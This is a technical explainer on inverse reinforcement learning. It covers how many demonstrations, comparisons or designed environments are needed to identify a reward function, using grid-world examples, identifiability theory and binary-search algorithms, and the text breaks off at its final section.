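# How many demonstrations, comparisons or designed environments it takes to identify a reward function

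## What it means to identify a reward by asking

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what someone wants from what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation. An agent then learns by trial and error to make the long-run sum of those numbers as large as possible. In IRL, an algorithm called the learner observes an expert, either a person or a simulated agent standing in for one. The learner assumes that the expert acts to maximise some reward function and tries to recover that function.

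Besides watching the expert, the learner can ask for a demonstration, ask which of two outcomes is better, or put the expert in an environment designed to reveal a particular preference. Each of these takes the expert's time, so it matters how many are needed before the reward function is known well enough to act on. Published answers range from a handful to many millions, and much of that range comes from differences in what researchers count.

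### A grid-world with two rewarding squares

An example uses six squares in two rows, with squares 1, 2 and 3 on top and 4, 5 and 6 below. A person starts on square 1 and at each step either moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. Each step that ends on square 3 brings a reward of 1, each that ends on square 2 brings 0.5, and the rest bring nothing.

Each square is a state, and each move (or staying put) is an action. The dynamics determine which state follows each action from a given state. In this grid the next state is certain, but in general the dynamics give probabilities. Adding a wall between two squares would change the dynamics. An environment here means the states, actions, dynamics and starting point, without the reward function. An environment plus a reward function is a Markov decision process, the standard model in the field. A policy names an action for every state, including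 states the person may never reach.

Somebody who stays on square 3 for ever collects an infinite sum, so researchers discount. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward at step t counts for γ^(t−1) of its face value. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = (1 − γ) · E[R(s₁) + γR(s₂) + γ²R(s₃) + …],

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the states after each step and E is the average over any chance in the dynamics. The factor 1 − γ keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a person who collects 1 at every step has a value of exactly 1.

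State occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in a state:

η(s) = (1 − γ) · [P(s₁ = s) + γP(s₂ = s) + γ²P(s₃ = s) + …].

These shares add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, three policies in the six-square grid come out as follows.

| Policy from square 1 | Occupancy of squares 1 to 6 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Walk through 2 to 3 and stay there | (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95 |
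| Step onto 2 and stay there | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Go round by the bottom row to 3 and stay there | (0, 0, 0.729, 0.1, 0.09, 0.081) | 0.729 × 1 = 0.729 |

The last column uses an identity that most of the theory depends on. The value of a policy is the dot product of reward and occupancy, V(π) = R · η, which is the sum over states of each state's reward times its occupancy. This follows from grouping the terms of the discounted sum by state instead of by time step, so that each R(s) is multiplied by η(s). *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) uses the identity in this form. When rewards depend on actions as well as states, the same construction works with visits to state–action pairs, which is how *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) defines occupancy.

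In this identity, the environment determines the possible occupancies, and the person's wishes appear only in R. If a demonstration comes from an optimal policy with occupancy η*, then R · (η* − η) ≥ 0 for the occupancy η of every alternative policy. Each alternative therefore gives one linear inequality on the unknown rewards, and the reward functions that satisfy all of them form a region with flat sides. A comparison between two walks through the grid gives only one inequality, which is why five demonstrations narrowed the region more than five comparisons did in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

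### Why one environment leaves many rewards possible

Now suppose the learner can't see the rewards directly. For simplicity, it already knows that square 3 is worth 1 and that four of the other squares are worth 0, so only the reward v of square 2 is unknown. It watches the person walk from square 1 through square 2 to square 3 and stay there.

That walk has value 0.9 + 0.1v, stopping on square 2 has value v, and going round by the bottom row has value 0.729. The observed walk is therefore optimal for every v between −1.71 and 1, and repeating the demonstration would not narrow that range. Someone who likes square 2 nearly as much as square 3 takes this route, and so does someone who dislikes square 2 fairly strongly, because it is on the direct route to square 3.

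A full policy gives more information than one walk, but not enough to identify v. From square 5, the person has two equally short ways to reach square 3, one through square 2 and one through square 6. If the person's policy is to go through square 2, then v is at least 0, and the range shrinks to between 0 and 1. The person's whole policy is the same for every v in that range.

Moving the walls reveals more about the unknown reward, v. With one wall between squares 2 and 3 and another between squares 2 and 5, square 2 becomes a dead end one step from the start, and square 3 is four steps away in the other direction. Staying on square 2 is worth v and the long walk is worth 0.729, so the person's choice shows whether v is above or below 0.729. A different arrangement of walls would test a different threshold.

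Amin and Singh (2016) make the point with a larger maze in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent takes the shortest path to a location x from wherever it starts. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps a second location y is rewarding too, but less so, and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit the same policy. In a second maze, with the walls moved, the agent's behaviour shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, and if no other square matters, the reward at y must therefore be at least 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, of the reward at x.

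Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who gave IRL its first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this difficulty degeneracy, because the observed policy is optimal for a large set of reward functions. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace the observation back to Russell in 1998 and stress that it holds even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in any environment. The ambiguity about y is harmful because it leads to wrong predictions as soon as the walls move.

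Larian and colleagues prove that a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous even after unlimited demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. This happens when changing the reward in some direction makes no difference to any walk available in that environment but does make a difference in another. The resulting error can be large. Amin and Singh simulated 10-by-10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five squares were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried a standard IRL method on 100 randomly generated mazes, one at a time, with a range of settings. Even the best combination got the reward of some square wrong by more than 5.

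This matters for AI because an agent trained only where two goals coincide may pursue the wrong one elsewhere. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. Under the standard method, which samples training mazes from a fixed distribution, the mouse learned to go to the corner. In new mazes it still went there, competently, when the cheese was somewhere else. When an agent keeps its skill but applies it to an unintended goal, the failure is called goal misgeneralization. Here it persisted until about 10% of the training mazes distinguished the two goals. The experimenters knew the true reward and supplied it throughout, but a learner doing IRL cannot count on being given it.

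### How much one answer can settle

There is a limit to how fast any learner can go, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate reward functions, one of them correct, and asks a question with k possible answers. Each candidate predicts one answer, so the question sorts the candidates into at most k groups, and the reply eliminates all the groups but one. The largest group contains at least N/k candidates, and in the worst case that is the group left over. After q questions at least N/k^q candidates remain. To get down to one, the learner needs k^q ≥ N, or

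q ≥ log N / log k.

The same reasoning can be drawn as a tree in which every question is a fork with k branches and every candidate must end up on its own leaf. *Optimal sets of questions for Twenty Questions* (2021) uses such trees for questions with more than two answers. For yes/no questions the bound is log₂ N, so a thousand candidates take at least ten questions. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) uses this bound as the benchmark for query complexity, the number of questions an algorithm needs to identify any candidate on the list. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Melo and Lopes, 2013), the learner chooses a state and asks the expert for the right action there. If the possible actions are four moves and staying put, each question has five possible answers, and the minimum for a thousand candidates drops to five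 questions.

This is a lower bound, and a learner may not be able to reach it because, as Nowak points out, a question that divides the remaining candidates in half may not exist. If 999 of the thousand candidates predict the same answer to every available question, one reply may eliminate only one candidate.

### Queries, environments, mistakes and trajectories

In theorems about identification, the accuracy ε is the largest error allowed, either in the reward of a state or in the value the learner loses by acting on its estimate. The confidence 1 − δ is the probability that the guarantee holds when the observations involve chance. When the quantities involved are large, O(f) means "at most some constant times f" and Ω(f) means "at least some constant times f".

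The theorems also count different things, so they give very different numbers for the same problem. One example is a grid of 100 squares, each with its own unknown reward, and a target accuracy of 0.01.

Suppose first that the learner can choose any dynamics and sees the expert's full policy in each environment. Amin and Singh use a form of binary search to prove that O(log(d/ε)) environments are then enough, where d is the number of states. If rewards are scaled so that the least-liked square is 0 and the best-liked is 1, their method needs 20 environments for this grid: seven to find the best-liked square, seven to find the least-liked, and six to place the other 98 between them.

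Twenty environments are enough for a hundred unknowns because the learner can ask many questions with each one. In the first round, the learner pairs off the squares and gets the result for all 50 pairs from the expert's policy. In each of the last six rounds, the policy gives the answer to a separate yes/no question about each of 98 squares. If the expert had to answer these questions one at a time, the same procedure would take 99 + 98 + 588 = 785 queries.

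The counting argument accounts for both figures. Fifty values between 0 and 1 can be spaced more than 0.02 apart, so that no single estimate is within 0.01 of two of them. With 98 squares there are 50⁹⁸ candidates, and telling them apart takes at least 554 yes/no answers, slightly fewer than the 588 that the last stage uses. A full policy that makes a two-way choice on each of the 98 squares has 2⁹⁸ possible forms, however, and setting k = 2⁹⁸ in the formula lowers the minimum to six environments, the same number as in the last stage.

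Mistakes are a different unit. In the protocol of Amin and colleagues, the learner does not choose its tasks, which can arrive in any order, and it proposes a policy for each one. It makes a mistake when that policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, and only then does the expert show the right behaviour. Their algorithm makes at most O(d² log(d/ε)) mistakes, and they show that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than Ω(d log(1/ε)). With the constants from their proof, the upper bound for the 100-square grid is about 164,000, while the lower bound is in the hundreds. The upper bound covers the worst possible sequence of tasks, so it is not a forecast of the expert's workload. A low count can also mislead, because if the same task comes back every day, the learner copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes, and learns nothing further about the reward.

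So far the expert has revealed a whole policy, or at least its occupancy, but a real person is more likely to provide a trajectory, which is a single run through the task. If the dynamics are random, one run is a random sample of the policy's occupancy. An average over n such samples typically has an error of about 1/√n, so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. When Amin and colleagues replace policies with single trajectories, each starting from the state where the learner went wrong, their upper bound is multiplied by this same factor, which is 10,000 at an accuracy of 0.01. The bound then holds with probability 1 − δ instead of always.

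| Unit | What the expert supplies each time | Who picks the task | Count for 100 squares at accuracy 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | A full policy | The learner | 20 |
| Query | One yes/no answer | The learner | 785 |
| Mistake | The occupancy of the best policy, after a poor proposal | Anyone, in any order | At most about 164,000 |
| Trajectory | One run from the point of error | Anyone, in any order | Upper bound larger by a factor of order 10,000 |

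The first two rows describe the same procedure. The difference between the second and third rows comes as much from the learner losing control over the tasks as from the change of unit. Accuracy in the third row refers to lost value, while in the first two it refers to the rewards themselves.

Whether to minimize environments or queries first depends on which are harder to provide. Larian and colleagues treat new environments as harder to provide, so their method first looks for the smallest sufficient set of environments and then for the fewest queries within them. Someone who can reconfigure a simulator for free but has to pay an expert by the hour would sensibly minimize queries first.

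## Deciding which rewards count as the same

The count of 20 environments for a 100-square grid depended on the convention that the least-liked square is worth 0 and the best-liked is worth 1. Without it, no number of environments would have been enough, because someone whose rewards run from 0 to 1 and someone whose rewards run from 10 to 30 can behave identically in every environment. Anyone setting a query budget therefore has to decide first which differences between rewards the learner must find.

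### Differences that no environment reveals

Amin and Singh call two reward functions behaviourally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states. Two changes to a reward function produce an equivalent one. Adding a constant c to every state's reward adds c to the value of every policy, because occupancies sum to 1. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the policies keep the same ranking. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are therefore equivalent, since subtracting 1 from each reward in the first and dividing by 3 gives the second.

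To avoid treating such pairs as different, Amin and Singh choose one representative of each family, the canonical form, by subtracting the smallest reward from every reward and dividing by the range. They also prove that any two reward functions with different canonical forms lead to different optimal behavior in some environment. For example, two people might both value the best state at 1 and the worst at 0, but the first values a third state at 0.4 and the second values it at 0.6. If one action always leads to the third state and another leads to the best or worst state with equal probability, only the first person will gamble.

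A constant reward fits every possible observation, because someone who is indifferent between all states may do anything, including exactly what a person with strong preferences would do. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore misjudge some people who are not indifferent. For this reason, the definition of identification places no requirement on the algorithm when the true reward is constant. For any other reward, the algorithm must recover the canonical form, either exactly or to within ε in every state.

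Amin and Singh use the term representational unidentifiability for the ambiguity due to shifts, positive scaling and the constant reward, which no experiment can remove. Experimental unidentifiability occurs when rewards with different canonical forms all fit the behaviour seen so far. In the six-square grid, for example, the value v of square 2 could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 until the walls moved.

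### A known bonus reveals the scale

In the later protocol of Amin and colleagues, each task can add a known reward R to the expert's reward θ, and the expert maximises the sum. In their driving example, R rewards completing a parking manoeuvre, while θ covers considerations such as not boxing in neighbouring cars. Two rewards θ and θ′ now count as equivalent only if θ + R and θ′ + R have the same optimal policies in every environment and for every R. This happens exactly when θ and θ′ differ by a constant, according to their proposition.

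One direction follows by the same argument as for shifts. If θ = θ′ + c, every policy is worth c more under θ + R than under θ′ + R, so the same policies are optimal.

For the other direction, suppose that θ − θ′ is not constant. Then it is lower at some state i than at some state j. Let the task reward be R = −θ′. Someone with reward θ′ gets a total of zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for them. Someone with reward θ gets a total of θ − θ′, which is higher at j than at i. Now consider an environment in which j is impossible to leave and a person at i can either stay there or move to j. Staying at i is optimal under θ′ but not under θ, so the sets of optimal policies differ.

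The indifferent person in this proof might still move to j, and then the two people would behave the same way. Choosing R = −(θ + θ′)/2 removes the indifference. The two totals become (θ − θ′)/2 and its negative, so one person moves and the other stays.

This is also why scale becomes identifiable. If one person values squares 1, 2 and 3 at 0, 0.5 and 1, and another values them at 0, 1 and 2, they act alike in every environment without task rewards. But if square 3 is walled off and every step that ends on square 1 earns a bonus of 0.75, the first person stays on square 1, where each step is worth 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second moves to square 2, where each step is worth 1 instead of 0.75. An indifferent person would follow the bonus, so the constant reward is no longer a special case either. The canonical form therefore only has to fix one reference state at 0, which leaves d − 1 unknown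 numbers, whereas the earlier convention fixed two states and left d − 2.

All this assumes that the expert values the bonus at its stated amount. A person may care less than that about points in a simulator, and then the learner would get the scale wrong.

### Potential shaping

The results so far concern rewards attached to states. If rewards can depend on the whole move, there is another change that behaviour never reveals. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment. Along any path the additions cancel:

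−Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γ²Φ(s₂) + … = −Φ(s₀).

All paths from a given starting point therefore gain or lose the same total. Suppose that in the six-square grid, with v = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, square 2 has potential 1 and the other squares have potential 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 |
| Staying on 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4 |
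| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Staying on 3 | 1 | 1 |

Walking from square 1 through 2 to 3 is still worth 0.1 × (1.4 + 0 + 8.1) = 0.95, and stopping on square 2 is still worth 0.1 × (1.4 + 3.6) = 0.5. Anyone who read the shaped rewards as likes and dislikes would conclude that the person places no value on stepping onto square 3.

Amin and Singh's list omits shaping because their rewards depend only on the state. The shaped reward for ending on square 2 is 1.4 or 0.4, depending on where the move began, so it can't be written as a single number per square.

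Many learners instead store rewards by state and action, as a table f(s, a). The shaping term must then be averaged over the possible next states, and this average depends on the environment's dynamics. A shaped table that leaves behaviour unchanged in one environment can therefore change it in another. For rewards in this form, most of the ambiguity from shaping is experimental unidentifiability, which a second environment can remove.

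### Experts who choose with some randomness

An optimal expert reveals which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert who reveals both. At each step this expert collects the reward f(s, a) plus λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, a measure of randomness that is highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy for such an expert is

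π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ),

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and then continuing in the best way. Better actions are more probable, and as λ shrinks towards zero the expert becomes an ordinary optimal one. A learner that knows λ can work out exactly how much better one action is than another from the ratio of their probabilities.

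Even with this extra information, one environment is not enough. For any choice of a number v(s) for every state, Cao and colleagues show that exactly one reward function explains the observed policy with v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′ and the sum runs over all s′. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v. Counting gives the same result. With six squares and five actions there are 30 unknown rewards, but the probabilities on each square sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 24 independent numbers and six remain free.

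A second environment gives a second version of the formula, with its own policy, dynamics and values but the same f. Setting the two versions equal produces one linear equation for every state and action, and the unknowns are the values of every state in both environments. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is fixed up to a constant if these equations leave nothing free except constant shifts. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run, and prove that it is necessary as well as sufficient. With |S| states, stack the rows

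[ I − γ₁T₁(a)   I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

for all actions a, where I is the identity matrix and T₁(a) and T₂(a) hold the transition probabilities in the two environments. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the stack has rank 2|S| − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent equations.

Two environments that each have two rooms, A and B, and two actions, stay and switch, are small enough to check by hand. Switching always works in the first environment and half the time in the second. The discount factor γ is 0.9 in both.

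| Room and action | Environment 1: A, B | Environment 2: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 |
| B, stay | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.1 |
| A, switch | 1, −0.9 | 0.55, −0.45 |
| B, switch | −0.9, 1 | −0.45, 0.55 |

The first three rows are linearly independent, and the last equals the first plus the second minus the third, so the rank is 3. This equals 2 × 2 − 1, so the two environments identify the reward up to a constant.

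In another example, the states are sun and rain instead of rooms, and the actions are walking and taking the bus. It rains on half of all days in the first city and on a fifth of days in the second, whatever the person does. The rows for walking are the same as the rows for the bus, so the rank is only 2. The learner finds out how much the person prefers the bus in the rain, but not whether the person minds rain. Adding 5 to every reward on a rainy day wouldn't change any choice in either city, and a third city with another climate wouldn't help. Economists call a variable like the weather exogenous, because it evolves independently of the person's actions. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes an exogenous variable, no number of experts is enough to identify the reward.

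Without such variables, two environments often seem to be enough. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and five actions, Rolland and colleagues found the required rank of 35 every time. Two versions of a 100-square grid also met the rank requirement when moves were disturbed with probability 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, as did a single version with two experts who discounted the future differently.

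In some cases one environment is enough. The extra freedom may disappear if the reward depends only on the state, and Cao and colleagues give the exact condition. The six-square grid meets it, so a learner could recover v from an expert of this kind without moving a wall. A deadline can also replace the second environment, because people with the same reward behave differently as time runs out. If the learner knows the value of the final position, four steps from square 1 are enough in this grid, because the expert can stay put and every square is within three moves.

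These small numbers depend on knowing each probability exactly, and an exact probability can carry any amount of information. An optimal expert's choice between two actions carries at most one bit, so with optimal experts the number of environments needed grows with the accuracy required. Cao and colleagues also warn that the equations may barely determine the reward. If switching rooms worked 99% of the time in the second environment, the rank would still be 3, but small errors in the estimated probabilities could cause large errors in the reward.

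### Three measures of success

Even with the representation settled, there are three ways to score a learner. The first is parameter error, the largest difference between the estimated and true rewards in canonical form. The second is how accurately the learner has recovered the whole feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the observations. The third is suboptimality in new environments, the most the expert would lose if the learner planned there with its estimate.

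The six-square grid shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that v is 0.99 and the learner, having seen the person's full policy, guesses 0.01. The parameter error is 0.98, almost the largest possible. A learner that reported the feasible set, all values from 0 to 1, would have made no error. In the original grid, the bad guess loses no reward because both values lead to the same policy. With walls around square 2, however, the learner takes the long walk to square 3, worth 0.729, when staying on square 2 would have been worth 0.99, so it loses 0.261.

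A small parameter error guarantees a small loss in every environment. Let η* be the occupancy of the best policy under the true reward R, and let η̂ be the occupancy of the learner's policy, which is best under its estimate R̂. Then R̂ · (η* − η̂) is at most 0, so the loss R · (η* − η̂) is at most (R − R̂) · (η* − η̂). If no reward is off by more than ε, this is at most 2ε, because each occupancy sums to 1. Small losses guarantee a small parameter error only if the new environments can be almost anything.

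Often the reward can't be identified, but a reward compatible with the demonstrations may still produce optimal behaviour in a new environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward compatible with two observed environments gives optimal behaviour in a third if and only if observing an expert in the third would rule out no more rewards. They tested this on a 400-state grid where a randomly changing wind pushes the agent. The reward can't be identified there because the wind is exogenous, meaning the agent's actions don't affect it. After four experts under different wind patterns, further experts added nothing, and a recovered reward that was visibly different from the true one still produced the optimal policy under a new pattern.

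Another way to make the reward identifiable is to restrict the reward class. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with an exogenous variable, the rank was 552, but identification required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (output, existing capital and new investment), they could recover the weights exactly.

Low parameter error is the safe target for a query budget if the learner may have to act in any environment. If the possible environments are known in advance, aiming for low suboptimality in them can avoid queries about preferences that don't matter there. Recovering the feasible set postpones the decision, and how many samples that takes is a separate question.

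### Acting on a reward that is still ambiguous

A learner may run out of questions before the feasible set is small enough. Most existing methods then pick some reward from the set and plan as if it were the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the feasible set. The loss depends on the purpose, and can be, for instance, the value lost by planning in a new environment or the distance between the chosen reward and the true one.

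The walled-in version of the six-square grid shows the difference. The learner knows only that v is between 0 and 1, and has to choose between staying on square 2, which is worth v, and taking the long walk, which is worth 0.729.

| Plan | Worst-case loss | Average loss if all v are equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on square 2 (best if the learner happens to pick v = 0.9) | 0.729 | 0.266 |
| Take the long walk (best for the average, v = 0.5) | 0.271 | 0.037 |
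| Go to square 2 with probability 0.271, otherwise take the long walk | 0.198 | 0.099 |

The random plan in the last row is the robust choice. It loses 0.198 when v is 0 or 1, and less in between. No plan can guarantee a smaller loss, and Lazzati and Metelli call this minimum the uninformativeness of the feedback. If it is too large, the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

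When the learner must output a reward function, the robust choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. This centre may lie outside the set. For example, if the evidence left only v = 0 and v = 1, the centre would be 0.5, which the evidence has already ruled out.

Lazzati and Metelli also built an algorithm that estimates how much someone prefers one policy to another by taking the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences in value that the feasible set allows. In a simulated road with three kinds of object, six pieces of feedback were consistent with any difference between −0.62 and 1.02. The algorithm reported 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Picking an arbitrary compatible reward could have doubled the worst-case error to 1.64. The algorithm's worst-case error was larger than its estimate, which shows that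 the feedback had not settled which policy the person preferred.

Worst-case planning can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. A second paper by Lazzati and Metelli (2025), *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, minimises the average loss instead. Because value is a dot product of reward and occupancy, minimising the average loss amounts to planning with the average reward, or centroid, of the feasible set. The long walk in the table is the plan that results from using the centroid.

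The average depends on how one weights the candidate rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all rewards in a cube, a common choice, can make some policies more likely than others before there are any demonstrations. They replace the cube with a set that removes this bias in the observed environment, though not necessarily in a new one.

With their weighting, the centroid has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, it gives a reward of 1 for the action that the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions. For an entropy-regularised expert who can reach every state, it is log π(a|s), which is Cao and colleagues' formula with v set to zero and λ to 1. Planning with these rewards mostly means repeating the expert's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested the method in a grid where each arrow key now moved the learner the opposite way, and the learner still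 tended to press the keys that the expert had pressed. That is reasonable if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to get somewhere.

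## When any environment can be built

A learner that can build any environment can identify the reward to any precision. Two papers prove this with a binary search. In Amin and Singh's 2016 algorithm, the learner changes only the dynamics between rounds. In Amin and colleagues' 2017 algorithm, it keeps one environment and changes the task reward, a known bonus added to the expert's own reward. In both, rewards depend only on the state, and each demonstration is a full policy.

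### A knock-out tournament for the best and worst states

Amin and Singh use two of the expert's actions and make any others copies of those two. The learner pairs up the states. In each state, one action keeps the expert there and the other moves it to the partner state, so it can't reach any other state. An optimal expert therefore ends up in whichever of the two has the higher reward, so if its policy is to stay in state s, then s has at least as high a reward as its partner.

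With 100 states, the first environment contains 50 of these contests. The next environment pairs the 50 winners, and so on, leaving 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, with one state sitting out whenever the number is odd. After seven environments, the remaining state is a best state, because every other state lost to one at least as good. If two states are equally good, either can advance. Seven more environments find a worst state in the same way.

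A single tournament could find both a best state and a worst state. The losers of the first round must include a worst state. After that round, winners can play winners and losers can play losers in the same environment, because the two groups have no states in common. This would cut the total for the 100-square grid from 20 environments to 13. Amin and Singh's algorithm does not include this refinement, but the same saving is possible with ordinary lists. *Communicating Algorithms*, a set of Dartmouth lecture notes, states that finding the largest and smallest of n items together takes at most 3n/2 comparisons, compared with 2n − 3 for finding one and then the other.

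### Gambles for the states in between

The learner now makes the best and worst states impossible to leave and sets their rewards at 1 and 0. In every other state, one action stays put and the other is a gamble that leads to the best state with probability p and the worst with probability 1 − p. Staying for ever is worth R(s) and gambling is worth p, so the expert's choice shows whether R(s) is above or below p. The learner starts at p = 0.5 and after each choice sets p to the midpoint of the remaining range. For a state worth 0.62, the search goes as follows.

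| Environment | Chance of the best state | Expert's choice | Remaining range for R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Stay | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Gamble | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Stay | 0.5625 to 0.625 |
| 5 | 0.5938 | Stay | 0.5938 to 0.625 |
| 6 | 0.6094 | Stay | 0.6094 to 0.625 |

The midpoint of the last range is 0.617, which is off by 0.003. After k environments the range has width 2^(−k), so its midpoint is off by at most 2^(−k−1). After six environments, the error is below 0.008. The same six environments also contain gambles for the other 97 states, each gamble with its own p.

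The tournaments take 2 log₂ d environments and the gambles take log₂(1/(2ε)), with each logarithm rounded up. The total is O(log(d/ε)), which completes the proof. Improving the accuracy from 0.01 to 0.001 adds only three environments. The learner doesn't need to know the discount factor, because every option leads to a constant reward forever, and experts rank constant rewards in the same order whatever their discount factor.

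Economists have long used this kind of question to measure preferences. YHEC's *Standard gamble* (2016), a reference page on health economics, describes a person choosing between years in some state of ill health and a gamble between full health and immediate death. The interviewer changes the probability of death until the person is indifferent between the two options. Amin and Singh's algorithm runs 98 standard gambles at once. The standard gamble follows from expected utility theory (von Neumann and Morgenstern, 1944).

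It also has their main weakness, which is that people misjudge probabilities. Someone who treats a 50% chance as 40% would stay in a state worth 0.45, and the learner would conclude that it is worth at least 0.5. *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* presents an alternative that is robust to such distortions, but it needs somewhat more complex gambles and usually a few more questions.

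Accuracy also depends on the scale, since 0.01 means 1% of the gap between the best state and the worst. If one state is a disaster worth −1,000 and the rest are worth between 0 and 1, all the ordinary states fall between 0.999 and 1 on the new scale, and a learner accurate to 0.01 can't tell them apart. To get within 0.01 in the original units, the learner needs 16 rounds of gambles instead of six.

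### One environment with a changing bonus

In the bonus method of Amin and colleagues, the learner picks any state as the reference, without a tournament, and sets its reward at 0. The learner assumes that the expert's reward θ(s) for every other state lies between −1 and 1. In each of those states, the expert can either stay put or move to the reference state, which it can't leave.

The learner attaches a bonus R(s), which can be negative, to each state except the reference. Staying is then worth θ(s) + R(s) and leaving is worth 0, so the expert stays if the sum is positive and leaves if it is negative. For example, a bonus of −0.5 tests whether θ(s) is above 0.5.

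In a state with θ(s) = 0.3, the expert stays when there is no bonus, so the reward is between 0 and 1. With a bonus of −0.5 the total is −0.2 and the expert leaves, which narrows the range to between 0 and 0.5. With a bonus of −0.25 the total is 0.05 and the expert stays, which narrows it to between 0.25 and 0.5. Four more rounds narrow it to between 0.297 and 0.3125, with a midpoint of 0.305.

The initial range has width 2, so after k demonstrations the midpoint is off by at most 2^(−k). Seven demonstrations bring this error below 0.01. In general, guaranteeing an error of at most ε takes log₂(1/ε) demonstrations, rounded up, regardless of the number of states. The tournament was necessary only because a learner that changes only the dynamics has no known quantity to measure against. Here the learner can measure against the reference state, which sets the zero, and the bonus, which sets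 the unit.

Amin and colleagues have the expert reveal the occupancy of each state instead of the policy, and in this environment the two are equivalent. The expert starts in one of the 99 non-reference states at random. None of these states can be reached from another state, so the occupancy of a state s is 1/99 if the expert stays in s and 0 if it leaves.

The gamble method works only if the expert weighs probabilities correctly, and the bonus method works only if the expert values the bonus at its stated amount. The bonus method tolerates some errors in the dynamics. If the action for staying sometimes failed and sent the expert to the reference state, the right choice would still depend only on whether θ(s) + R(s) is positive. In the gamble method, however, an error of 0.05 in a probability shifts the estimate by about 0.05.

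### Why the number of states drops out

The number of states drops out because a full policy gives the answer to one yes/no question in every state at once. These answers have to be independent, so the environment is designed so that the expert can reach only the current state and the reference from any given state. The choice there then depends on a single unknown reward. In an ordinary maze, the best move from one square depends on the rewards of many others, so a hundred choices may all give much the same information.

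Larger problems therefore need longer answers but not more demonstrations. At an accuracy of 0.01 the counts are:

| States | Environments, gamble method | Demonstrations, bonus method | Yes/no answers in those demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 7 | 63 |
| 100 | 20 | 7 | 693 |
| 1,000 | 26 | 7 | 6,993 |
| 1,000,000 | 46 | 7 | 6,999,993 |

The counting argument shows that the bonus method can hardly be improved. With 99 unknown rewards between −1 and 1, success requires at least 658 yes/no answers. A demonstrated policy that chooses between two actions in each of 100 states provides at most 100 answers, so no method of this kind can guarantee success with fewer than seven demonstrations.

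The minimum number of environments would be lower if each answer gave more information. If the expert had a separate action leading to each of the 100 states, one environment would reveal the best state, because the expert would go there and stay. Exact action probabilities give even more information, which is why Cao and colleagues usually need only two environments.

### Counting one answer at a time

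Suppose the expert reveals the choice in only one state per query, as in Melo and Lopes's setting. Neither binary-search paper gives a total for this case, but the total can be derived from the papers' algorithms.

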